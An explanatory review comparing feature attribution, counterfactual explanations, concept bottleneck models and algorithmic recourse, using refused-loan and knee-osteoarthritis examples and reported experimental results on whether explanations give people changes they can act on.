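# Explainable AI, Concept Bottleneck Models and Algorithmic Recourse: How They Relate and Whether They Support Decisions People Can Act On

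## What do feature scores, counterfactuals, concepts and recourse each tell a person?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people. A predictive model is a function f that takes a description x of a case and returns a prediction f(x). A learning algorithm fits this function to past cases with known outcomes, and the result may combine millions of numbers in ways that no reader could follow. Lenders use such models to decide on credit, and researchers build them to grade medical images. In both settings, people want to know why the model gave its prediction and what would have led to a different one.

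Three lines of research address those questions. Explanation methods show what a prediction depended on. Concept bottleneck models first predict properties with ordinary names, such as "bone spurs present", and base their final prediction on them, so an expert can read and correct those properties. Algorithmic recourse identifies changes a person could make to get a different decision. This section compares them using two examples, a refused loan and a graded knee X-ray.

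In the loan case, x is a row of features, which are recorded facts such as income, age and number of credit cards. The model predicts whether the applicant will repay. A prediction of f(x) = 1 leads to approval, and f(x) = 0 leads to refusal. In the knee case, x is the grid of pixels in an X-ray, and f(x) is a grade for osteoarthritis, a disease of the whole joint that causes pain and loss of movement. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (Wang, Ru and colleagues, 2025) describes grade 2 as definite bone spurs and possible narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 as large spurs, definite narrowing and severe hardening of the bone.

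### The same decision described four ways

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a nearby input for which the model would have made a different, specified prediction. *Detected concepts* are the human-readable properties that a model found in its input. A *recommended action* is something the decision subject, the person the decision is about, could do to get the prediction they want.

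| Output | Question it answers | Refused loan | Graded knee X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What did the prediction depend on? | Age and the share of available credit in use score among the top four features | Uneven joint space and narrowing on the inner side score highest, averaged over many X-rays |
| Counterfactual explanation | What input would have given another answer? | The same application with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 | The same X-ray, redrawn with small changes that move it to the neighbouring grade |
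| Detected concepts | What did the model find in the input? | "Irregular income", detected in raw bank transactions (hypothetical) | "Joint space narrowed on the inner side", "bone spur on the thigh bone" |
| Recommended action | What can I do now? | Go from five credit cards to three, or cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000 | Exercise and, where appropriate, weight loss, though neither aims at the grade |

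The loan attribution comes from *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), which applied SHAP, a widely used attribution method, to a model that had turned down an applicant in a public credit dataset. The income example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). That paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different *and all other variables had stayed constant*. A person who finds a better-paid job changes employer as well as income, and perhaps address too, so the sentence about £45,000 can be true of the model and still be only a rough guide to what would happen if that person took the job.

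The example of the credit cards and the debt comes from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), which proposed sending refused applicants a list called a flipset. Each item on the list is a change, or a small group of changes, that would be enough on its own to turn the refusal into an approval. Unlike the sentence about income, a flipset leaves out anything the applicant cannot do.

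*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from recommended actions by the question each answers. A counterfactual explanation tells a loan applicant what profile would have got the loan, while a recommended action tells them what they could have done to reach that profile. A lender can find the profile by querying its model. To recommend actions, it must also know how the applicant's features affect one another in the world, which the model does not contain. The survey covers more than fifty technical papers, the vast majority of which deal with profiles.

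Income and debt are already concepts that people understand, so a concept detector would be useful in the loan case only if the lender's model used rawer data, such as thousands of bank transactions.

In the knee case, the recommended action fits badly. The osteoarthritis guideline from NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England, recommends therapeutic exercise for everyone with the condition and weight-loss support for those who are overweight. It lists the benefits as less pain, better function and a better quality of life, and does not present either treatment as a way to improve an X-ray. It also advises against routine imaging to guide non-surgical care, and recommends clinical assessment over numerical severity scores when deciding whether to refer someone for joint replacement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *Osteoarthritis*, add that treatments able to modify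 the disease remain limited and that people with substantial structural damage may have only modest symptoms. So a patient has few ways to lower the grade and, unlike a loan applicant seeking approval, little reason to want the model's output changed for its own sake.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

SHAP and LIME, an older related method, probe f from outside after it has been trained for accuracy to assign the scores. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation. Counterfactual and recourse methods usually take the model as given too. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula.

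Concept bottleneck models are partly readable. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes them as neural networks with an intermediate layer that explicitly represents a set of concepts. The model computes f(x) = h(g(x)), where the concept detector g turns the input into concept values and the label predictor h turns those values into a prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for knee X-rays with ten concepts, covering joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides, and bone spurs and bone hardening at four sites each. Because h receives only these ten values, a radiologist can override one and see how the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues also used simple linear probes to try to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network after training. The average error was 0.68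 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model, which suggests that experts' concepts are easier to build into a model than to find afterwards.

A single system can mix the two approaches, so an explanation may describe only part of it. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) measures narrowing, spurs and hardening separately and converts them into fifty numbers. One model predicts the grade from those numbers alone, and SHAP explains that model. The deployed model also uses the whole image and agrees far better with the reference grades (0.84 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The SHAP scores therefore explain a weaker model than the one that issues the grade. Irfan and colleagues also tested the deployed model directly by setting the narrowing measurements to zero, and the share of grade 4 knees it graded correctly fell from 88% to 0%. This is good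 evidence that the deployed model relies on the measurements, but a clinician still has no comparable account of what the image contributed.

A readable model also doesn't guarantee that people can change the decisions it makes about them. Ustun and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier, which is about as transparent as models get, may leave some applicants with no way to get approved.

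### Action sets and fixed predictions

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) represents an action as a list of changes, a, that moves a person from features x to features x + a. The *action set* A(x) contains every action that a person with features x could take, including doing nothing. Some changes to a single feature are excluded because they are impossible. Nobody can alter their age at will, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Some combinations of changes are also impossible. For example, an applicant who gains two more years of account history also gets two years older, so an action that adds the history without the age is not in the set.

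The *desired prediction* is the one the person hopes for, here f = 1. A person has recourse if at least one action in A(x) leads to it. A *fixed prediction* is the opposite case:

f(x + a) = 0 for every a in A(x).

Cheon and colleagues give a constructed example of how such predictions arise. A lender records only whether applicants are 60 or older and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. Among younger borrowers, the loan was repaid by 30 of the 40 with that much in savings and 10 of the 50 with less. Among older borrowers, it was repaid by 10 of 40 and 10 of 30 respectively. The most accurate model approves younger applicants with at least 60,000 in savings and refuses everybody else. Saving enough would get a refused 35-year-old approved but would make no difference for a 65-year-old, even though 20 of the 70 older borrowers repaid. Maximising accuracy on two innocuous-looking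 columns is enough to produce this result, without any rule aimed at excluding older people.

Cheon and colleagues found the same pattern in lending data. Across three public datasets and three types of model, between 0.2% and 53.1% of refused applicants had fixed predictions. The researchers counted only constraints that hold for everyone, so the true shares may be higher. An applicant whose rent takes all their spare income may have no practical way to reduce a debt, but the calculation would still treat reducing it as possible.

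Fixed predictions are a defect in some applications but not in others. Kothari and colleagues note that a content moderation model *should* assign fixed predictions, because otherwise a malicious user could change a few features to get past the filter.

### Who is supposed to act?

"Actionable" is a favourite word in this literature, and its meaning shifts with the person who is to do the acting.

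For the person subject to a decision, an output is actionable if it identifies a change they can make to their own situation that leads the same model to the desired prediction. Ustun and colleagues use this sense when they contrast income, which a person can alter, with age or marital status.

A decision-maker who uses the model's output, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, needs something they can check against the case and then accept or override. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact in the image for a bone spur. When she corrects the concept, the model's grade changes, although the patient's knee has not. Irfan and colleagues have a similar user in mind, a clinician without specialist training who compares the measured findings with the X-ray before trusting or challenging the grade. Indonesia, where several of them work, has 1.2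 radiologists per 100,000 people. If a knee is graded 2 instead of 3, the patient could miss out on a surgical referral.

The developer can change the model itself, so an output is actionable for them if it exposes a fault they can repair. Poeta and colleagues list detecting model biases as one use of concept-based explanations. Kothari and colleagues design their test for fixed predictions to be run as an audit during development and again after deployment. Counterfactuals can also be primarily for the developer. Wang and colleagues generate altered knee X-rays that cross the boundary between neighbouring grades, and use them as extra training data to make the classifier steadier near that boundary.

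The same explanation can be useful to some of these people and useless to others. For images, an attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the regions with the most weight in the prediction. *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning*, a 2020 study of knee X-rays, presents heatmaps for images that the network had graded correctly. The colour fell on the joint in the images of grades 0, 3 and 4, but missed it altogether in the grade 2 image. A patient can do nothing with that information, while a radiologist has a reason to look at the image again, although the grade was right here. A developer learns that the network may be using the wrong part of the picture and can retrain it. Often nobody follows up such a clue. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2023 systematic review, lists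 several studies that printed heatmaps without explaining them further.

Learning that a prediction is fixed is also more useful to some people than to others. It gives a refused applicant nothing they can change, though perhaps a reason to try another lender. A loan officer with the authority to override the model could use the information, and a developer could reconsider the feature responsible.

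### How the methods arrived

Machine explanations are older than any of these techniques. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis, but models that learn from data have no such rules. Methods for highlighting the influential parts of an image date from 2013 at the latest, and the general-purpose attribution methods LIME and SHAP followed in 2016 and 2017. Late in 2017 Wachter and colleagues made the legal and philosophical case for counterfactual explanations, though the catalogue by Karimi and colleagues includes four earlier methods, the oldest from 2014. Ustun and colleagues posted their work on recourse in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019, noting that machine learning researchers had not yet studied the subject formally. Koh and colleagues published concept bottleneck models in 2020 and described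 them as a revival. Systems for recognising faces and animals had used the same design in 2009, before neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels became more accurate.

### A claim of convergence that could fail

The three lines of research overlap. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for next time, and the last of these aims is recourse. A concept bottleneck model also provides counterfactuals, since a radiologist can delete the narrowed joint space from the list of concepts and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. All of these methods change an input to a model, or to part of one, and observe the output. If convergence means only that they share this procedure, they have already converged, but an applicant or a patient learns very little from that.

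The stronger version of the claim, which is the one worth testing, has three parts. First, for a given model and person, the features or concepts that an explanation marks as important are mostly ones whose change would produce the desired prediction. Second, making the change in the world has the same effect as making it inside the model. Third, people who receive such an output decide better, or fare better, than people who receive only the prediction. Each part could be false. High-scoring features may regularly be ones the person cannot usefully change, editing a concept may flip a prediction that the corresponding real change would not, and users with explanations may do no better than users without them.

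## Can a list of important features tell a person what to change?

Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. According to Cheon and colleagues, many lenders run SHAP or LIME on their model and put the highest-scoring features in a letter. An applicant who reads "credit utilisation" in that letter will probably take it as something to work on. Whether working on it would help depends on what the scores measure.

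### How LIME and SHAP score a feature

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. LIME first breaks the case into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies with some parts removed and records the model's output for each. It gives each copy z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, so closer copies count more. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a handful of parts, and the coefficients are those parts' importance scores. Researchers call this formula a local surrogate because it stands in for the model only near x. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the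 model is strongly non-linear even near x, no linear formula will match it well.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when one knows only the features in the set S. With M features in all, the score of feature j is

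φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, reveal the person's features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when feature j appears, and average that movement over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the gap. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scores have this property while also meeting two further conditions. One of them is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

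The lender described earlier uses a model that approves only applicants under 60 with at least 60,000 in savings. The model approves 40 of the 160 past borrowers, so its average output is 0.25. For a refused 65-year-old with little saved, considering age first lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, because the model approves nobody of that age, and savings then change nothing. If savings are considered first, they account for the whole drop. Averaged over the two orders, age and savings score −0.125 each. A list of reasons would rank them equally, even though this person would be refused the loan however much they saved.

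Giving older applicants a way to get approved would make the lender's model less accurate. It now classifies 120 of the 160 borrowers correctly, but would classify only 100 correctly if it also approved older applicants with enough savings.

A feature's SHAP score can also understate how much changing that feature would help. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 of income. An applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP score of zero for income, although earning £10,000 more would raise their credit score by 20 points. SHAP measures how a person's features move their prediction away from the average, but someone deciding what to change needs to know how the prediction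 would move from where it is now.

### One score, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how poorly feature scores can indicate what to change, for any scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output for an input x and the model's average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to x.

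If a model has only one feature, completeness (the requirement that feature scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average output) means that the feature's score equals that difference. Two models can have the same f(x) and the same average output even though one is increasing at x and the other is decreasing, so the score can't show whether to raise or lower the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with many features. For any score and any behaviour near x, there is a model that has both. A user might try to judge from the score alone whether raising the feature would raise the output. In the worst case, the user's chance of being right when the answer is "yes" plus their chance of being right when it is "no" is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The result applies to classes of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise-linear shapes, such as ordinary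 neural networks, but not to linear models.

This is a worst-case result, so a particular lender's model might behave better. To test this in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the importance scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting which direction would raise the output. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but every method was at about chance on images. The researchers recommend defining the question first and then querying the model many times to answer it directly.

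### Counting the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues do this for recourse. Their *responsiveness score* is the share of possible changes to a feature that would produce the desired prediction. The calculation starts with an intervention v, which changes feature j alone by an amount the person could manage. The term z(v) stands for its downstream effects on other features. The full action is a = v + z(v), and Aⱼ(x) is the set of all such actions that start from feature j. The score is then

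μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = desired prediction, given a in Aⱼ(x) ),

with every action in the set equally likely. A feature is responsive if its score is above zero.

In their worked example, a model has refused a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. This person could pay off one, two or all three loans. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would create only one new profile, which the model would approve, so that feature scores 1. The person can't change their age, so it scores 0.

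The score of 2/3 is the chance of success for an applicant who picks a new number of loans at random, which real people don't do. An applicant who pays off two loans is refused, although paying off only one would have succeeded. Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound because a real person may face limits that the calculation leaves out. That is true of whether a feature is responsive at all, but not of the fraction. If this applicant could afford to pay off only one loan, that option would succeed and the score would rise to 1. A score of zero is more dependable because removing options can never make an unresponsive feature responsive.

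The scores can be computed by enumeration or sampling. Enumeration works when the features take discrete values, such as whole numbers or yes and no. For each new value of feature j, a solver finds the smallest action that achieves it while respecting every constraint, records the resulting profile, rules that action out and searches again until no possible actions remain. Running the model on all the recorded profiles gives the exact score. Sampling also handles continuous features. A program proposes a random action within the limits on each feature, checks that the combination is possible, and repeats until it has N valid profiles. The estimated score is the share of these profiles that the model approves.

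A 99% confidence interval with a margin of one percentage point takes 461 samples if none of them succeeds but 16,581 if half do, so dead ends can be detected with relatively few samples. Neither procedure requires access to the model's internals, and the profiles can be computed once and reused for any number of models. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends the sampling approach to changes whose downstream effects are uncertain.

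If every feature scores zero, either the prediction is fixed or the person would have to change several features together to alter it. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list and alerting developers or regulators in the first case, and adding a warning in the second. Separate methods can certify that a prediction is fixed, and *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) does this for whole regions of possible applicants.

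### What refused applicants would have read

To test existing practice, Cheon and colleagues used three public datasets: 5,842 applications for home equity credit released by the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 German loan applications, and 120,268 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) on 80% of each dataset. For each person a model refused, they listed up to four top-scoring features, the number the US consumer finance regulator recommends. They then enumerated each person's options to see whether changing any listed feature alone could lead to approval.

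They also tried to fix this by setting to zero the scores of features that nobody can change before choosing the top four. The table gives the results for logistic regression as percentages of refused applicants.

| | FICO | German | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction is fixed | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Changing one feature can be enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Only joint changes work | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
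| SHAP list has no responsive feature | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| The same, after the repair | 70.3 | 65.1 | 33.1 |
| LIME list has no responsive feature | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| The same, after the repair | 76.8 | 59.4 | 56.0 |

The attribution methods explain only part of this failure. In the FICO data, only 41.0% of refused applicants could succeed by changing one feature, so even a perfect list could not have helped the other 59.0%. SHAP's lists included a responsive feature for 22.7% of applicants, a little over half of those whom a list could have helped, and LIME's did so for 7.3%. A lack of responsive features explains less of the German result, because nearly three quarters of refused applicants had one, but SHAP's top four features never included it.

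Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples, a SHAP list for an applicant with a fixed prediction included the average age of their accounts and the share of revolving credit in use. Changing these features would not have changed the decision, even though both look like things a borrower could improve over time.

Filtering out features that people can't change helps most in the German data, probably because only 9 of the 36 features there are changeable, so the filter removes many entries from the lists. It helps much less in the FICO data, where 31 of 43 features are changeable. The filter removes the same features for everyone, so it drops age but keeps a debt that a particular applicant could pay off without affecting the prediction. Even after filtering, only 0.2% of SHAP's lists for the FICO logistic regression consisted entirely of responsive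 features.

Other models gave broadly similar results. With XGBoost on the FICO data, 82.3% of SHAP's lists had no responsive feature. The best case was a random forest on Give Me Some Credit, where changing one feature could reverse the decision for 93.2% of refused applicants, and 73.2% of SHAP's lists named at least one such feature. Yet only 0.5% of those lists contained nothing but responsive features, so an applicant could easily choose the wrong one to work on. These results are strong evidence against the first part of the convergence claim, that for most features an explanation marks as important, changing the feature would produce the desired prediction.

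The true share of fixed predictions could be higher, because these counts leave out personal limits. In the German data it could also be lower, because the researchers treated the size and length of the loan as unchangeable, although an applicant can often ask to borrow less. Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only responsive features in every test, but this was guaranteed because the test and the score use the same calculation. No applicant read or acted on any of these lists.

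Even when a feature is responsive, a list that gives only its name may be poor advice. Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept income and credit use as continuous numbers, and examined the 23,459 people it refused. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at any level below 50.4%, and also between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting their credit use to 66% would have worked, but cutting it further to 55% would not.

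Income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's lists and was responsive in 20.6% of those, but in 10.7% of cases the applicant's income would have had to fall. One person earning 4,100 a month could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Neither applicants nor lenders would want such a change. It is a quirk of the fitted model, and a lender could avoid it by choosing a model, such as logistic regression, in which more income always moves the prediction in the same direction. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists included at least one feature that was responsive, worked at any value past some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect.

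Counterfactual explanations give the amount and direction of a change, but they can also fail to account for what people are able to do. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) reports that the success rates of two established methods fell from 99.3% to 40.9% and from 97.3% to 43.2% when only feasible changes counted. A typical recommendation was to raise the average age of a person's accounts from 38 months to 74, which would require having opened them three years earlier.

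### Catching errors and discrimination

Defenders of attribution can reply that recourse was never its only purpose. Cheon and colleagues say the reasons US lenders give should expose discrimination, reveal decisions based on wrong information, and help people succeed next time. A feature can serve the first two aims without being responsive. For example, if the age-and-savings model refuses a 65-year-old with ample savings, age scores about −0.41 and savings about +0.16 when the features are treated as independent. The applicant can't change their age, but these scores give them good grounds for a discrimination complaint.

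Developers have used attributions in this way with some success. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. LIME exposed a fault that this accuracy figure had hidden. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. In another of their experiments, people without machine learning expertise used LIME to identify which of two classifiers would work better on new data.

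The reply is fair, although the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits it too. They proved that SHAP can also do no better than guessing at whether a model's output responds to small changes in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature it shouldn't use. A high score is more informative, because when SHAP treats features as independent, a feature that the model never uses scores zero, apart from sampling error. A score for age that is clearly above zero is then evidence that the model uses age. To address discrimination, Cheon and colleagues prefer dedicated audits and training less discriminatory models. An applicant can correct a mistaken record only if the letter also gives the value on file, which a list of features alone does not.

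### Why advice sometimes has to jump

For some models, no attribution method can both always point people towards approval and be stable, meaning that nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*.

"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" treats an explanation as an arrow φ(x), with one number per feature, attached to each person x. The explanation is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a person can reach a profile they would be satisfied with, such as an approved one, the arrow points towards some such profile y. In symbols, φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0, so the arrow's length doesn't matter. If no such profile is in reach, the arrow may point anywhere. The explanation is *robust* if φ is continuous, meaning that a small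 enough change in x produces only a small change in φ(x). The paper's theorem is that, for any limit on how far people can move and almost any definition of what they want, there is a continuous model f for which no φ is both recourse sensitive and robust.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the proof. After Van Erven struggled to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, the researchers imagined an automatic check that accepts a photo only if the person stands out enough from the background. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, scaled so that the check accepts a photo when |x| is at least 1. Suppose the user can change x by at most 1.

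- If x lies between −1 and 0, darkening the background by the full amount brings x below −1, and the check accepts the photo. Brightening it leaves x below 1, which isn't enough. The arrow must be negative.
- If x lies between 0 and 1, the same reasoning runs in reverse, and the arrow must be positive.
- If x is exactly 0, either direction works. The arrow may have either sign, but it can't be zero, because a zero arrow points nowhere.

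A continuous function that is negative just below 0 and positive just above it must equal zero at 0. The third case rules this out, so the advice can't be continuous there. Shrinking the arrow near the middle doesn't help, because it must still have some length at the middle.

The conflict arises when users can shift x by at least 1 but less than 2. Everyone can then succeed, but people on different sides must move in different directions. If users could shift x by less than 1, they could not change the predictions for photos near the middle, so the arrow could pass through zero there and the conflict would disappear. If they could shift it by 2 or more, everyone could succeed by brightening the background. To prove the general theorem, Fokkema and colleagues build a similar model for any given limit on how far people can move. It has a stretch of refusals between two regions of approval,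 laid out along a line through the space of features.

The theorem does not cover every model, but a single squared term is enough to cause the conflict, so Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most decision trees and neural networks. Existing methods are either discontinuous or sometimes fail to give the user a useful direction. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slope over slightly altered copies of the input, is always continuous. For f(x) = x², however, it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so a user there who wants a higher output gets no direction. The researchers also tested several methods on simple icons standing in for photographs. For one rejected image, the gradient methods and one version of LIME pointed in a useful direction, while SHAP and another version of LIME did not. For a second image, every method failed.

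Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem. The change that takes a person to the nearest approved profile is always recourse sensitive, so for some models it must differ sharply between nearly identical people. In the photo example, the nearest acceptable value is −1 for a user at −0.01 and 1 for a user at 0.01. The first is told to darken the background and the second to brighten it, and both instructions are correct. These jumps happen where two approved profiles are equally near. Such ties may be rare, but there are always people just to either side of them, and in extreme cases everyone is close to one.

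When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep the recourse and give up the stability. That seems right, since consistent advice is of little use to a person if it doesn't work. But instability can also cause problems. Neighbours who compare letters may reasonably suspect unfair treatment, and Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, point to evidence that a dishonest provider can exploit unstable methods to give some groups better explanations than others. Responsiveness scores avoid the jump only by leaving out the direction. "Change the brightness" is true on both sides of the middle, but the user still has to find out whether to raise or lower it.

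### Ways round the conflict

One option is to use only models whose approval region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved profiles contains only approved profiles. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest-profile arrow is then continuous, provided people face no constraints on which features they can change. Each person has a single nearest approved profile, which shifts without jumps as their own profile changes. A linear model qualifies, as does any rule that approves everyone above a threshold. The photo check doesn't, because there is a gap between its two accepted regions. Few of the flexible models that lenders might prefer for their accuracy would qualify either.

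Another option is to give the advice in more abstract terms. The same advice, "increase the contrast", is correct for every rejected photo. Fokkema and colleagues describe a similar case with two features, where the model approves everyone outside a circle. Advice about the original features fails at the centre, but advice to increase the distance from the centre works everywhere. This approach requires a quantity that people understand and that the model uses in a simple way. The person must also work out how to make the change.

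The third is to offer several options instead of one. Leofante and Potyka study a method that lists every counterfactual at most ε farther from the person than the nearest one. They prove that if two people with the same prediction are less than ε/2 apart, the nearest counterfactual for each also appears on the other's list. With ε = 0.1 in the photo example, users at −0.02 and 0.02 would both see "darken" and "brighten". The guarantee covers only the nearest option, since a counterfactual right at the ε limit can drop off the list after an arbitrarily small change in the person's features. Complete lists can also be very long or even infinite, with many entries almost the same. Leofante and Potyka therefore keep a small, varied selection, which in their experiments was more stable than the output of DiCE, a leading method for producing sets of counterfactuals.

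Their guarantee doesn't account for what each person can do. The user at 0.02 would have to shift the brightness by 1.02 to make "darken" work, but in this example nobody can shift it by more than 1. Removing the options a person can't reach makes every item on the list usable, but it also brings back the difference between neighbours that the longer list was meant to remove.

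## How is a recommended action computed, and when would it work?

Recourse methods treat the applicant's question as an optimisation problem and search for the smallest or easiest change that would produce the desired prediction. Whether a person can use the answer depends on which changes the search includes and on the assumptions it uses about their effects.

### The nearest approved profile

Wachter and colleagues look for a profile without asking how the person would get there. Given a person's features x and a target output y′, they search for the profile x′ that solves

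min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, and the second grows with the distance d between the new profile and the person. A program finds the best x′ for a small λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The search uses the same tools that train a neural network, but it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed. It can get stuck at a profile that is better than similar profiles but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

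The suggested distance is d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Minimising the sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas minimising squared differences tends to produce small changes to all of them.

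An experiment with law students' data shows how much these choices matter. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the counterfactuals gave some students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers allowed only those two values, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Adjusting for each feature's spread gave a more believable profile, with a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3.

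For the black students in the example, the restricted counterfactuals always changed race to white. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, but it gives the students nothing they can act on. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

### The cheapest possible action

Ustun and colleagues exclude such answers by searching over actions instead of profiles:

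minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = desired prediction and a in A(x).

The solution to this problem is the easiest action that gets the person approved. If there is no solution, no action available to the person can change the prediction. A failed search for the nearest profile can't establish this, because it may have missed an action that exists.

Their method covers linear models. It limits each feature to a grid of values, which turns the task into an integer program that standard software can use to find the best solution or prove that none exists. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The software needs the action set as equations and inequalities, and Kothari and colleagues show how to translate everyday facts into that form. Here xⱼ is the current value of feature j and aⱼ is the change to it.

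| Fact | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can't change | Number of dependants | aⱼ = 0 |
| It can only go up | Whether the person has applied before | aⱼ ≥ 0 |
| It takes whole values within limits | Number of accounts, at most 10 | xⱼ + aⱼ is one of 0, 1, …, 10 |
| Exactly one category applies | Two yes/no columns, "married" and "single" | (xⱼ + aⱼ) + (xₖ + aₖ) = 1, with each bracket 0 or 1 |
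| One change brings another | More years of account history (j) mean a higher age (k) | aⱼ ≤ aₖ |

Methods for computing actions have the most trouble with whole numbers, categories and linked features. For example, a method that changes features in small steps along the model's gradient can return a marital status of 0.4, when the only valid values are 0 and 1. Kothari and colleagues call an output that breaks a constraint a loophole. The opposite failure is a blindspot, where a method finds no action although one exists. Methods that search only the profiles of people already in the data are prone to blindspots.

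Costs are harder to pin down than constraints. For audits, Ustun and colleagues use the largest percentile shift,

cost = maxⱼ | Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ) |,

where Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature j is at most v. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. For the lists they would send to applicants, they use a different cost, which treats going from the 90th percentile to the 95th as harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. Both formulas assume that equal percentile shifts are equally hard in every feature, unless an expert supplies other weights.

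An experiment using the audit cost found that routine modelling decisions can greatly change people's options. Several models were trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers, with a penalty that pushes the model to use fewer features. Strengthening the penalty barely affected the error rate. But everyone had recourse under a weak penalty, while under a strong one some people had none, and the median cost for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Those people had no recourse because the model used a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with one recording a recent default, which can change as time passes.

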